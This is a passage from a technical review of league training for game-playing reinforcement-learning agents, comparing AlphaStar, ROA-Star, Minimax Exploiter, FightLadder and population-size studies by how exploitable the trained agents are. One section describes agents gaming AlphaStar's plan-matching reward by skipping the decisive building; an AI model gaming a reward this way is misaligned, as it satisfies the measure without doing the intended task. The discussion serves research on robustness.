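AlphaStar was weak against the cannon rush even though the strategy was already known. Vinyals and colleagues included it in their examples of the 17 test strategies. DeepMind also reported in January 2019 that agents in an earlier prototype's league favoured cannon rushes at first and discarded them as training progressed. A gap in the list of opponents is therefore not the obvious explanation. The agents may have met the rush but never learned to scout for it reliably, or met it too rarely later in training to keep the right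 habits. We can't tell which from the replays alone.

That earlier prototype also suffered AlphaStar's best-known defeat. In December 2018 it won all five games against Dario "TLO" Wünsch, who was not playing his usual race, and then all five against MaNa. It had fewer restrictions than the later version and could see all visible parts of the map at once. DeepMind also used a different agent for each game, drawn from the league's equilibrium mixture, so neither player could study one opponent over a series.

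In January 2019 MaNa beat a new AlphaStar prototype that had to move a camera around the map as people do. DeepMind internally rated this agent above 7,000, higher than the final AlphaStar later scored on Battle.net, though the two scales may not be comparable. The agent relied on large numbers of one unit, the Stalker, and MaNa countered with careful scouting and an army of Immortals (*AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, 2019).

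Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, attributes MaNa's win to the agent's blatant failure to manage its units sensibly, which MaNa found and exploited. He considers three explanations for this failure: the agent couldn't cope with the camera, it had trained too briefly (seven days, half as long as the agents MaNa had lost to), or all the agents had such flaws and MaNa needed six games to find one. He thinks the first two mattered most. The agent seemed less able to handle events on opposite sides of the map, which fits a problem with the camera.

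One loss by a half-trained prototype is weak evidence about the final agents, which came from a redesigned league with much longer training. But it does show that a high rating earned against the league guarantees little, since a skilled person beat the agent in their first game.

### What the league cost

Each of the 12 learning agents used 32 of Google's third-generation TPUs (specialised AI chips) for 44 days, for a total of 384 TPUs and 16,896 TPU-days. The Register's *Thought you were good at StarCraft?* priced this at $3,244,032, using Google's public rate of $8 per TPU-hour, and noted that DeepMind no doubt paid much less.

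The estimate leaves out the ordinary processors that ran the game. Each learning agent played 16,000 games at once, on hardware roughly equal to 150 processors with 28 cores each. The whole league ran 192,000 games at once on about 50,000 cores. Vinyals and colleagues also used around 130 million games between agents to analyse the league and another 20 million for the small experiments.

Nine of the 12 learners were exploiters, so three quarters of the training computation went to agents that DeepMind never intended to use:

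| | Learners | TPU-days | Cost at the public rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents | 3 | 4,224 | $0.81 million |
| Main exploiters | 3 | 4,224 | $0.81 million |
| League exploiters | 6 | 8,448 | $1.62 million |

Exploiters therefore quadrupled the compute used for training compared with running the three main agents alone for the same time. Nobody measured how much exploitability they removed, so it is unclear whether the extra compute was worthwhile. The nearest figure is the gain of 284 Elo points in the small experiments, which used about a twentieth as much training.

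Training one new exploiter against the frozen Protoss agent for another 44 days would have tested the agent's robustness directly. With the same hardware as any other learner, this would have taken 1,408 TPU-days, a twelfth of what the league used. The new exploiter would have trained for more than 40 times as many steps as any main exploiter did between resets. A high win rate would have revealed a weakness that the league had missed, while a low one would have been much stronger evidence of robustness than the falling ratings of exploiters that started again about once a day.

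## Later leagues: making exploiters stronger and cheaper

AlphaStar's exploiters could start again about once a day because each had enough hardware to become competitive in that time. Teams with smaller budgets found that the same design worked much worse. In 2020, Han and colleagues at Tencent rebuilt the league for TStarBot-X with hardware that processed about a fiftieth as many training steps per second as AlphaStar's. They trained only the Zerg race on one map, and their network had 20 million parameters, compared with AlphaStar's 139 million.

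### Too little variety in a smaller copy

Their first league copied AlphaStar's roles, with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. The main agent kept improving, but within five days nearly every agent was building the same five kinds of unit (Zerglings, Roaches, Banelings, Queens and Ravagers), and other units gradually disappeared. An earlier run with a different network lasted 20 days and ended with much the same armies.

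Han and colleagues blame the exploiters' training time first. On their hardware, an exploiter would have needed more than ten days to train for as many steps as AlphaStar allowed, so the league would have gained very few opponents. When they shortened the training period, the exploiters could hardly catch up with the main agent, and the gap widened as the main agent improved. The summaries of human strategies that AlphaStar used to keep its main agents varied also had less and less effect as training went on.

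Zerg-versus-Zerg games may offer fewer good strategies. In AlphaStar's own online replays, the Zerg agent built only Roaches, Zerglings, Ravagers and Queens whenever it faced another Zerg player. Some of the narrowness therefore probably comes from the matchup rather than the small budget.

### Where an exploiter starts

Most of the remedies change where an exploiter begins after a reset. Han and colleagues first made six specialised versions of their human-trained network by training it further on replays that featured a particular unit or tactic, such as flying Mutalisks or an early attack with workers. They then added three new kinds of exploiter:

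| Exploiter | Starting point after a reset |
|---|---|
| Main exploiter, as in AlphaStar | The general human-trained network |
| Specific exploiter | One of the six specialised networks |
| Evolutionary exploiter | The earlier evolutionary exploiter that does best against the current main agent |
| Adaptive evolutionary exploiter | An earlier one that wins 20% to 50% of games against the current main agent, as close to 50% as possible |

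An exploiter that continues from an earlier one doesn't have to spend a long time training back up to a competitive level, but it explores a narrower range of strategies. An evolutionary exploiter can add several strong copies with almost the same strategy to the league, which makes the main agent's estimates of its own chances of winning swing sharply. An adaptive evolutionary exploiter supplies opponents slightly weaker than the main agent. It returns to the human-trained network when no earlier version qualifies, so it tends to produce many short lineages, while the plain evolutionary exploiter produces a few long ones.

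They also dropped the league exploiters, which were too weak to be useful at this scale. They conjecture that the main agent would learn about as much from the same number of extra self-play games. They didn't test this, and league exploiters had added 131 Elo points in DeepMind's small experiments.

Another change helped the main agent learn replies that it would rarely discover. The standard answer to Mutalisks, for example, is a ground unit called the Hydralisk, which needs a special building, which in turn needs an upgraded base. A player makes each of these decisions perhaps once in thousands of steps, so random exploration seldom puts them together. The researchers wrote a few such rules by hand and penalised the agent for departing from them:

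penalty = KL(rule's choice ‖ agent's choice) in the chosen situations, and 0 everywhere else.

The penalty can be removed once the agent has learned the behaviour. This remedies the third kind of failure, where the network doesn't learn a reply. Adding more exploiters would not necessarily have done so.

The new league used a much wider range of units. The main agent adapted its army to three exploiters with different strategies, using Hydralisks against Mutalisks and detectors against Lurkers, which attack from underground. It won every game against one diamond-ranked player and one master-ranked player, and beat a second master 4–1. But each person played at most five games, and neither master normally played Zerg. The researchers also changed so much at once that no one can tell from the results which remedy helped.

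The main agent still scouted poorly, and it overfitted to strong exploiters. For a while it built anti-aircraft defences whenever an opponent walled off its base, even when it had seen no flying units. One of the strongest exploiters at the time opened with a wall and followed it with Mutalisks. PFSP had presumably made that exploiter a large part of the main agent's training, and the agent learned a habit that helped against this opponent but wasted resources against others.

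### ROA-Star: giving each exploiter a plan

Huang and colleagues, also at Tencent, presented ROA-Star in 2023. They trained Protoss agents, again on one map. In their copy of AlphaStar's league, exploiters beat the main agent early on but gradually became unable to. They suspect that an exploiter free to try anything has too much to explore once its target is strong. ROA-Star therefore gives most exploiters a specific plan to follow.

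Each plan, like AlphaStar's z, lists a human player's opening buildings and units. The researchers grouped similar plans from 120,938 human replays and selected 193 that covered the range. As the main agent practises these plans, the system keeps running averages of how often the agent wins with each one and how much the agent's buildings and units differ from the plan.

An *exploitative exploiter* starts as a copy of the current main agent and receives a plan from the 10% with which the main agent wins most often. Because it already plays as well as the main agent, it can spend its whole training period improving how it controls its units with that plan. An *explorative exploiter* starts from the human-trained network and receives a plan from the 15% that the main agent follows least faithfully. It looks for weaknesses against strategies that the league has barely tried. Each exploiter keeps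 its plan until the next reset, whereas the main agent draws a new one for each game.

Following an unfamiliar plan is difficult, and AlphaStar's reward for matching one is easy to game. An agent can collect most of the reward by producing the common units on the list and omitting the building that makes the strategy work. Explorative exploiters get credit only for items completed in order before the first mistake. An agent that builds the first four items but misses the fifth gets credit for four, whatever it builds next. An extra loss term, −log(probability of choosing the missed item), then trains the agent to choose the fifth item more often.

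The researchers compared the two rewards on six rarely used plans. After 400 million steps, agents trained with AlphaStar's reward never built the last item in a plan after completing everything before it. Agents trained with the new reward built it in 50% to 80% of the games in which they got that far.

At each reset, an exploiter had a 50% chance of becoming explorative, a 30% chance of becoming exploitative and a 20% chance of working as in AlphaStar. The league had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters.

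The new exploiters kept up with the main agent better than the old ones did, but they seldom dominated it. In 50 days, the main exploiter added 113 copies of itself to the league. It trained for at most 400 million steps between resets, stopping sooner if it beat the main agent in over 70% of games. If it trained at the same speed as the main agent, running to the limit every time would have produced about 110 copies, so almost none of the main exploiters can have reached 70% early. This fits Huang and colleagues' description of the late opponents as evenly matched with the main agent.

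### Predicting and scouting the opponent

A main agent can meet the right opponents and still lose if it doesn't detect what they are doing. AlphaStar scouted little. To address this, ROA-Star uses a second network to predict the enemy's hidden position.

The researchers trained the predictor on human replays. An encoder compresses the enemy units and buildings that the player can see, and nothing else, into a short list of numbers. A decoder uses these numbers to predict how many of each unit and building the enemy has, which technologies it is researching and where its important buildings are. The encoder stays fixed during league training, and every agent receives its output as an extra input.

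The same predictor provides a reward for scouting. Let H(t) be the prediction error (the cross-entropy) at time t. Every 30 seconds the agent receives

max(H(t) − lowest H in the next 30 seconds, 0).

If a scout finds a hidden building and the error drops from 5.0 to 4.2, the reward is 0.8. The agent is not penalized when the error rises, because the enemy's position becomes harder to guess as a game goes on. Training can use the true position to calculate the error, but the finished agent plays without access to that position.

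Huang and colleagues tested main agents with and without prediction against four opponents, each trained on one fixed plan:

| Opponent's strategy | Win rate without prediction | With prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Void Ray (aircraft) attack | 54% | 60% |
| Hidden Dark Shrine (invisible units) | 50% | 56% |
| Stalkers with a Twilight Council (teleporting units) | 22% | 52% |
| Disruptor (explosive unit) attack | 48% | 58% |

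Three of the gains are modest, but the agent without prediction had a serious weakness against the Stalkers, while the agent with prediction won about as often as it lost. The agent with prediction also changed its first technology building to suit the opponent and discovered new enemy buildings much sooner.

### How much more robust ROA-Star was

To separate the effects, the researchers trained five versions for five days each and played their main agents against one another. The table gives each final agent's lowest win rate against any main agent saved from the other versions.

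| Version | Lowest win rate |
|---|---|
| Copy of AlphaStar | 6% |
| With exploiters given random plans | 12% |
| With opponent prediction and scouting reward | 19% |
| With exploitative and explorative exploiters | 21% |
| ROA-Star, with both changes | 50% |

Choosing plans by the main agent's record worked better than choosing at random. The two changes added 15 and 13 percentage points separately, but 44 together. This would make sense if the exploiters supply unfamiliar strategies and prediction lets the main agent recognise them in time to respond. However, this is only one comparison, and there is no sign that the researchers repeated the runs to see how much the figures vary by chance.

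They then trained ROA-Star and the AlphaStar copy for ten days on equal hardware. Each main agent played 100 games against every model saved in either league, including exploiters.

| | AlphaStar copy | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest win rate | 1% | 44% |
| Average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Relative population performance | 0.22 | 0.78 |

The average win rates differ by only 14 points, but the lowest win rates differ by 43. At least one saved model beat the copy in 99 games out of 100, even though the copy's average win rate was 70%.

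The lowest win rate covers only existing models, though. Huang and colleagues trained no new exploiter against either finished agent, so 44% is an upper limit on ROA-Star's win rate against its worst opponent, and the true figure could be far lower. The pool also favours ROA-Star. Each main agent had practised against its own league, so its unfamiliar opponents came from the other one, and those ROA-Star faced were weaker and less varied than those the copy faced. A fairer pool would include models from a third source.

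The copy is also a weak stand-in for AlphaStar because its main agent trained for only about 9.5 billion steps (ten days at 11,000 steps a second), or 5% of what an original main agent received. The researchers argue that ten days is enough for a valid baseline because main agents improve steadily. But steady improvement in strength doesn't mean the gap in robustness would have stayed the same with longer training.

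The same caution applies to the fading of the exploiters. ROA-Star's time limits were a tenth of AlphaStar's. If the copy used them too, its exploiters had a tenth as many steps to recover from a reset, the same condition that ruined the first TStarBot-X league. The result is good evidence that exploiters fade when they train briefly against a strong target, but it is unknown whether AlphaStar's own exploiters faded as badly.

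### Twenty games against the same professional

Huang and colleagues also let people study one agent and return with a plan, which AlphaStar's anonymous tests had prevented. Three professional Protoss players each played 20 games against the final ROA-Star agent, in two ten-game sessions held a week apart. They could watch replays during the breaks, and the researchers encouraged them to look for weaknesses in different ways. Two of the three chose to be paid three times as much for a win as for a loss.

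| Player | World rank among Protoss players | ROA-Star's wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| Jieshi | 19 | 10–10 |
| Cyan | 25 | 12–8 |
| MacSed | 39 | 10–10 |

ROA-Star also won three of five games against herO, then ranked second, and all 20 of its games against amateurs.

ROA-Star started well against all three professionals, but its win rate fell as they learned how it played. The final scores understate that decline because they include the early games. ROA-Star had won at least three of the first five games against each player, so Jieshi and MacSed must each have won at least eight of the last 15. The researchers conclude that nobody found a strategy that could beat the agent continuously. That is true over 20 games, but ROA-Star's win rate was falling, and a 10–10 score is compatible with a true win rate from about 27% to 73%.

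Even so, these series are a better test of robustness than anything DeepMind published for AlphaStar. People adapted to one fixed agent, with time and money to help them, and the agent did not collapse. It also stopped a professional's cannon rush by scouting it in time.

Training used 64 Nvidia V100 GPUs and 4,600 processor cores for each of the four agents over 50 days, or 12,800 GPU-days in total. Huang and colleagues claim savings of "orders of magnitude" over AlphaStar, which overstates the difference. The main agent trained for 44 billion steps, about a quarter of AlphaStar's 190 billion. The league as a whole used about 13 times fewer steps, but a factor of three of that reduction came from training four agents instead of 12, because the league covered one race instead of three.

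Training a new exploiter against the finished agent for five days, on the hardware of a single agent, would have taken only 320 GPU-days, or 2.5% of the compute used for the league. The exploiter would have trained for about 12 times as many steps as any main exploiter did between resets.

### The Minimax Exploiter

ROA-Star narrows the search for weaknesses. *Minimax Exploiter* (Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues, 2024), from McGill University and the games company Ubisoft, instead gives the exploiter more feedback as it searches. An exploiter normally learns only at the end of a game whether its moves worked. But the main agent in a league already has a network that estimates how well it is doing in any position, and the exploiter can use those estimates as hints. The researchers wanted a league that game developers could retrain whenever a game's design changed, which is impractical if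 training takes weeks.

After each move, the exploiter receives

R − α × γ × (1 − d) × max Q(next position, a), taken over the main agent's possible moves a.

R is the ordinary reward from the game, and Q is the main agent's estimate of how a move will turn out for it. The weight α is between 0.005 and 0.1 in the experiments, γ is a discount factor of 0.995, and d is 1 when the game is over and 0 otherwise. The exploiter gets more reward when its move leaves the main agent with only bad options.

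The researchers shift the hint so that it is never positive, which prevents the exploiter from prolonging a favourable position to collect more reward. Suppose a win is worth 10 and a loss −10, with α = 0.01. If the main agent rates its position at 6, the hint subtracts about 0.16 from the exploiter's reward, and at −8 it subtracts about 0.02. Winning quickly is therefore always better than waiting.

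The method is limited because a main agent's estimates are least reliable where it has a weakness it has never encountered. An agent that doesn't recognise a cannon rush will keep rating its position highly while the cannons go up, so the hints will steer an exploiter away from the attack that works. Bairamian and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates will be inaccurate, so they give them a small weight and still use the real result of the game. The method should therefore speed up the discovery of attacks that the main agent already partly understands, but there is less reason to expect it to help with attacks the agent has never encountered.

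The first tests were in noughts and crosses and Connect 4, against a search program. The exploiter used the program's evaluations and learned much faster than a standard agent in both games. In Connect 4, where the program looked only three moves ahead, an agent trained on the evaluations alone lost most of its games, but training on a mixture of evaluations and real results still worked. In the Atari game Boxing, the hints worked much better than rewarding only the final result, but a simple reward for every punch landed worked better still.

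The main test was For Honor, a commercial sword-fighting game. Bairamian and colleagues ran a league with one main agent and one main exploiter, no league exploiters and no human data. They ran four copies of the game on one machine and trained on two GPUs. An exploiter joined the pool once it beat a frozen main agent in 85% of duels. The Minimax Exploiter joined the pool 11 times in each of three 24-hour runs. Exploiters rewarded for landing hits or for avoiding them joined nine times in their best runs, and ordinary exploiters joined fewer times. Over 100 hours, the Minimax Exploiter joined 16 times, 23% more than the ordinary exploiter's 13.

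They then played the best main agent from each league against the others, with 1,000 duels per pair:

| Main agent trained with | Against ordinary | Against Minimax | Against defensive | Against aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary exploiters | – | 20% | 67% | 24% |
| Minimax Exploiters | 80% | – | 70% | 66% |
| Defensive exploiters | 33% | 30% | – | 21% |
| Aggressive exploiters | 76% | 34% | 79% | – |

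The Minimax league produced the strongest agent, which won at least 66% of its games against each of the others. But only four agents were compared, each from the best of several runs. The table also shows that the number of successful exploiters is a poor guide to the main agent's strength. In their best runs, the league with defensive exploiters produced more successful exploiters than the ordinary league, but its main agent lost to the ordinary league's main agent two times out of three. A main agent may learn little from exploiters that all succeed in similar ways.

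### What developers kept and what they dropped

Elsewhere, developers mostly simplified the league. In *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2023) describe a league for simulated 11-a-side football. They used one main agent and one exploiter, leaving out the league exploiter to save computation. For variety, they first trained several populations with different rewards, such as one for active defending, and used the best policy from each.

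Their attempts also show how one opponent can make a whole population less varied. When they included the game's built-in team from the start, the first policy learned to charge forward and catch that team offside. Each later policy inherited this style and changed it only slightly, whatever the reward. When two of these teams played each other, they stood in each other's penalty areas and nobody defended. Inheriting from the last policy saved training time but reduced variety, as it did for TStarBot-X's evolutionary exploiters.

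In *Advancing DRL Agents in Commercial Fighting Games*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) present Shūkai, which plays Naruto Mobile, a commercial fighting game with over 400 characters. They argue that agents with identical networks tend to explore the same strategies, so they added variety by giving the league exploiter different inputs from the main agent. The exploiter's inputs identify the opponent's character, and it quickly learns the best reply to each one. The main agent's inputs identify its own character but describe the opponent only through quantities such as health and attack reach, which helps it play against characters it never faced in training.

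After 70 hours, this league's main agent scored 22% higher on ordinary playing strength than one from a league trained on the same hardware whose agents all had identical networks. Shūkai has played over 500 million games against people, but its developers slow its reactions so that players can beat it, and it hardly needs to be unexploitable as a practice partner.

These leagues cost very different amounts:

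| System | Agents trained at the same time | GPUs | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| TStarBot-X | One main agent, with exploiters taking turns | 288 | 33 days |
| ROA-Star | Four | 256 | 50 days |
| Minimax Exploiter in For Honor | Two | 2 | Up to 100 hours or so |
| Shūkai | Three | 12 | 78 hours |

For none of the four did the developers train a new exploiter against the finished main agent.

Some papers from 2026 use the word "league" for a pool with no exploiters. In *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026), the pool holds one strong earlier agent and copies of the learner saved every 200 updates, and PFSP picks the opponent. The poker program in *AlphaExploitem* (2026) keeps a fixed number of its best past versions and adds a new one only if it rates higher than the weakest. This rule can discard a specialist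 that beats the current agent but loses to most opponents. The program therefore also trains against a long record of older versions and a set of deliberately flawed players, mainly so that it learns to exploit opponents' mistakes.

### Direct tests, and strong play without a league

A few recent studies did train new attackers, though in smaller games or against agents trained by simpler methods. The clearest result in favour of exploiters comes from *Learning to Contest* (2026), which studies a group of six agents sharing a resource that a selfish member could take. One version trained against a fixed adversary that always claimed the resource, and another against a growing pool of learned exploiters, as in PSRO. An unprotected group has an exploitability of 6 on the study's scale. Measured with a best response, exploitability was 1.90 to 2.24 after training against the fixed adversary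 and 1.20 to 1.51 after training against the pool. The pool's advantage held at every level of competition for the resource, but the task is far simpler than StarCraft.

The Pokémon study *VGC-Bench* (2025) shows that an agent with impressive results can still be highly exploitable. Its best agent combined imitation of people with fictitious play, and won games against a player who had qualified for the World Championships. New exploiters, starting from the imitation network, then reached a win rate of about 100% against all four agents tested after only 3 million steps. The best agent trained without exploiters, so this result isn't evidence about leagues that use them. But *Reinforcement Learning* reports that in a fighting-game benchmark, a new exploiter won 94% of the time against a league-trained agent, even though league training had reduced exploitability.

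Plain self-play has become a stronger alternative to league training. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent for a real-time strategy game with hidden information. It trained only against its current self, with no human games and no reward except for winning or losing. Training took seven days on four GPUs. The agent came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. An earlier agent by two of the same researchers, which used human replays and a population of opponents, reached only the top 25.

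Generals.io is much simpler than StarCraft, and the two agents differed in more than their training opponents, so this comparison doesn't isolate the value of a population. The 256 games against one leading player are stronger evidence, because the agent won 74% of them even though that player had over 12 times as many games as any professional played against ROA-Star. A person may miss a weakness that a trained exploiter would find, but these results make it harder to justify the compute a league needs by playing strength alone.

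## Population size and robustness in smaller games

The teams that built the StarCraft leagues did not report training new exploiters against their finished main agents. In smaller games this test takes little computation, and Czempin and Gleave used it to find out whether training against more opponents makes an agent harder to exploit. Retraining the robot runner against a single adversary had left it vulnerable to the next one, and they suspected that one adversary was too few.

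### Up to 80 opponents in Laser Tag

The method trains one agent, the protagonist, against n opponents that have identical networks and differ only in their random starting weights. In each round, every opponent first learns to beat a fixed protagonist, and then the protagonist learns against all the opponents while they stay fixed. The opponents are exploiters, but unlike AlphaStar's they are never reset, and the protagonist meets only their current versions. Each opponent trains for as many timesteps as the protagonist, so training the whole population takes n + 1 times as many timesteps as training the protagonist.

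For each population size, Czempin and Gleave trained five protagonists from different random seeds and attacked each with three new adversaries, which makes 15 attacks. The protagonists trained for 25 million timesteps and the adversaries for up to 50 million.

One of the two games was a zero-sum version of Laser Tag, in which a player who is hit loses the point that the other player gains. An attack succeeded once the adversary's average score rose above zero. This took under 15 million timesteps on average against agents trained by plain self-play, though some of those agents were hard to attack. Attacks generally took longer against agents trained with populations of 20, 40, 60 or 80 opponents. The results were noisy, and adding opponents helped less as the population grew, but with 80 opponents the adversary needed almost twice as many timesteps as it did against self-play agents.

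| | Self-play | 80 opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's total training (timesteps) | 25 million | 2,025 million |
| Attacker's training before it wins, on average | Under 15 million | Under 30 million |
| Attacker's training as a share of the defender's | Under 60% | Under 1.5% |

The defender did 81 times as much training to make the attacker do twice as much. Czempin and Gleave think this is often acceptable, because a developer may have far more computing power than an attacker and can sometimes limit how many games outsiders play against the agent. They also argue that more self-play is usually useless once an agent has stopped improving, but that the developer can still use the computation to train it against more opponents. They didn't test this by giving a self-play agent 81 times as much training.

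When the adversaries kept training, they eventually beat the protagonists on average. Adversaries attacking self-play agents got worse after about 20 million timesteps, so by the end of the test self-play looked like the more robust method. The researchers suspect that training an adversary against self-play agents is less stable. This instability wouldn't protect an agent in practice, because an attacker can save its best version. But the choice of when to stop the attack can determine which defence seems better.

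Adversaries' results also varied less against agents that had trained with larger populations. Self-play produced some robust agents and some weak ones, and a developer couldn't tell which kind they had without attacking the agent.

### Two opponents in Simple Push

In the other game, Simple Push, a defender and an aggressor move around a plane containing two landmarks. Each tries to be closer than its opponent to the target landmark, but only the defender knows which landmark that is. The aggressor has to work it out from the defender's movements.

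Czempin and Gleave couldn't find a successful attack in the original game. They then let each player send one of 50 symbols to the other at every step. The symbols don't affect the score, so the best strategy is to ignore them. With this addition, an adversary playing the defender scored almost twice as much against a self-play aggressor as the aggressor's normal opponent did. Attacks also succeeded with 100 symbols but failed with 10. Presumably the aggressor had learned to react to the symbols in ways an adversary could exploit.

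Aggressors trained against 2, 4, 8 or 16 opponents were about equally robust. New adversaries needed at least as many timesteps as the aggressor's own training to outperform its normal opponents, and with twice as many they outperformed them, but not by much. Training with two opponents required three times as much training in total as the aggressor alone, and training with 16 required 17 times as much, with no visible benefit from the extra 14 opponents.

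Czempin and Gleave's explanation is that Simple Push has only a few broad strategies, while Laser Tag allows more variation. Another possible explanation is that a second opponent is enough to teach the aggressor to ignore the symbols. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents an agent needs depends more on how many broad strategies a game has than on how many positions it has. If it grew with the number of positions, the method would be impractical in large games, where each opponent also takes longer to train.

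### A league attacked by new exploiters

In *FightLadder*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested a league in the same way. They compared five training methods in the video game Street Fighter, with the same character, Ryu, on both sides. In independent learning, each side trains against the other's current version, so it resembles self-play with two networks. In the two-timescale version, one side learns much more slowly than the other. The other three methods were fictitious self-play, PSRO and a league that followed AlphaStar's rules, with one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters on each side.

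All the agents started from a network that had trained against the game's hardest built-in opponent. After training, the researchers froze the highest-rated agent from each method and trained a new exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving. They repeated this with three random seeds.

| Method | Training steps, left / right (millions) | Elo, left / right | New exploiter's win rate against left / right agent |
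|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | – | – | 99% / 99% |
| Independent learning | 46 / 46 | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Two-timescale learning | 51 / 46 | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 647 / 630 | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |
| Built-in opponent | – | 1395 / 1541 | – |

Li and colleagues measure exploitability by the exploiter's win rate. Against an unexploitable agent, the exploiter would win about 50% of games, because both players have the same character.

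The league used 14 times as many training steps as independent learning and produced a much stronger agent. On the left side its agent was 600 Elo points higher, which corresponds to winning about 97% of games against the independent learner. But it was almost as easy to exploit. A new exploiter beat it 94% of the time, against 96% for independent learning, and on the right side the league's agent was slightly easier to exploit than the independent learner. PSRO had the lowest exploiter win rate, 88% on the right side, but one of the highest on the left. Most of these gaps are no bigger than the variation between seeds, which was up to five percentage points. Fictitious self-play used more than five times as many steps as independent learning, and its agents were no stronger and somewhat easier to exploit.

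Li and colleagues read the table more favourably, concluding that methods such as the league and PSRO can improve robustness, though they acknowledge that every method ended far from equilibrium. They compare the trained agents with the starting network, which lost 99% of its games to an exploiter. However, independent learning improved on the starting network by about as much without any population. The results therefore support training against an opponent that also learns, but give little reason to think that a population adds robustness. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 thesis by one of the researchers, repeats the figures and both of their conclusions.

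The table gives only the exploiter's final win rate, so the league may still have slowed the attack, which was the benefit Czempin and Gleave measured in Laser Tag. The agents were also not very good. The built-in opponent had a higher rating than all of them on the right side, and only the league's agent beat its rating on the left. A league that trained for longer might be harder to exploit.

Results inside the league looked much better. At one stage of training, the left side's main agent beat every agent on the right except the main agent, so it beat even the exploiter meant to expose its weaknesses. The final agent still lost 94% of its games to an exploiter given enough time to train. This is a good reason to be cautious about the falling ratings of AlphaStar's exploiters.

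People found a weakness without a training run. The agents often blocked when a person attacked, but people beat them fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as staying in a defensive posture and throwing well-timed low kicks.

### Comparing training opponents in Pokémon

*VGC-Bench*, the 2025 Pokémon study in which new exploiters won about 100% of games, also compared ways of choosing training opponents, with the same number of training steps for each method. The researchers attacked the highest-rated agent for each of four team collections, containing 1, 3, 10 and 30 teams. Judging by the ratings, two of these agents came from fictitious play, one from self-play and one from the double oracle. None of the three methods gave visible protection. This is only weak evidence against the double oracle, because the researchers attacked a single network and not its equilibrium mixture.

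The study varied the number of teams, not the number of opponents. Training with more teams made the agent stronger with unfamiliar teams but weaker with a familiar one. The agent trained with one team beat the agent trained with 30 teams in 92 games out of 100 when both used the team they had in common. With unfamiliar teams, the 30-team agent won 67 games out of 100.

### How many opponents are enough

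*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) argues that a population has to be large enough to cover the cycles at its current level of skill. It describes a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height is strength and width is how many strategies at that strength beat each other in cycles. The top is narrow at the bottom, where a few strategies lose to everything, and wide in the middle, where many styles counter one another. It narrows again towards perfect play.

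In the simplest version, the strategies form layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so cycles occur only within a layer. Training keeps a population of fixed size and repeatedly replaces one member with a new strategy that beats all the current members.

Suppose one layer has five styles, numbered 0 to 4 around a circle. Each style beats the next two and loses to the other two. A sixth strategy, in the layer above, beats all five. Whether training finds it can depend on the population size:

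| Population size | What can happen |
|---|---|
| 1 | Style 1 gives way to 0, then 4, 3, 2 and 1 again, forever |
| 2 | Styles 2 and 1 both lose to 0, which replaces 2; then 4 replaces 1, 3 replaces 0, and so on forever |
| 3 or more | No style beats three others, so the only possible addition is the sixth strategy |

The general guarantee requires a population of five here, the size of the whole layer. A strategy that beats every member can't come from a layer below the strongest member's. If the population contains all of that layer, the new strategy can't come from there either, because it would have to beat itself. It must come from a higher layer. Once training is above the widest layer, the layers get smaller, so the same population remains large enough. A population that starts below the widest layer needs to be as large as that layer.

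Real games don't divide so neatly, so Czarnecki and colleagues instead group strategies into clusters by repeatedly finding an equilibrium and setting aside the strategies it uses. They prove that if a population contains an entire cluster, any strategy that beats every member belongs to a stronger cluster.

One study of population size used around 1,000 players for each of several small games, including noughts and crosses, Connect Four and Go on tiny boards. Most were search programs that looked different distances ahead, and some tried to lose. Training started with the weakest players and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest player that could beat the population on average. Small populations went round in cycles. Larger ones improved before getting stuck in a cycle, and above a critical size training reached the best strategies in almost every experiment. A population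 of one was enough in a purely transitive game, but no population size was enough in an artificial game that was purely cyclic.

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, repeated the experiment with data from a collection of over a billion online games between people. Cycles were most common among players rated 1300 to 1700, and training converged with populations of 50 or more. However, each "strategy" was a band of player ratings, so the 50 probably depends on how wide the bands are and doesn't mean that a chess program needs 50 opponents. Sanjaya and colleagues also point out that the critical population size need not match the size of the largest cluster, because covering one cluster ensures that the next addition is stronger, but not that the population will cover the next cluster.

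### What the theory can and cannot predict

A developer can't use the theory to calculate the right population size in advance. Finding the size of the widest layer would mean searching the entire game tree, which would be enough to solve the game. The layers can also be too large for any practical population to cover. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In their construction, the two players fill every point on the board except the centre, and each signals an identity number by the order in which they place their stones. A table agreed in advance then determines whether Black resigns or plays the last stone and wins.

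These strategies are weak, and nobody would play Go this way. But a population can't cover all the strategies of middling skill in such a game, so it helps to start training above that level. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that search and imitation of human play do this, so training needs to supply less variety. Their table of results between 900 AlphaStar agents also has the spinning-top shape, widest at middling skill, but they caution that this reflects how the league produced its agents, not necessarily StarCraft itself.

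Simple Push fits the theory well. If the game has very few broad strategies, two opponents could cover them, and another 14 would add nothing. Laser Tag is harder to explain, because robustness rose gradually rather than jumping at a particular population size. Perhaps 80 opponents were still too few. They may also have played in far fewer than 80 different ways, since they differed only in their starting weights. Czempin and Gleave ask whether fewer, deliberately different opponents would work as well.

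Most of the Street Fighter agents were weaker than the built-in opponent, so they were probably still in the wide part of the spinning top, where agents of similar skill play in many different styles. A league with four learners on each side might cover only a small share of those styles.

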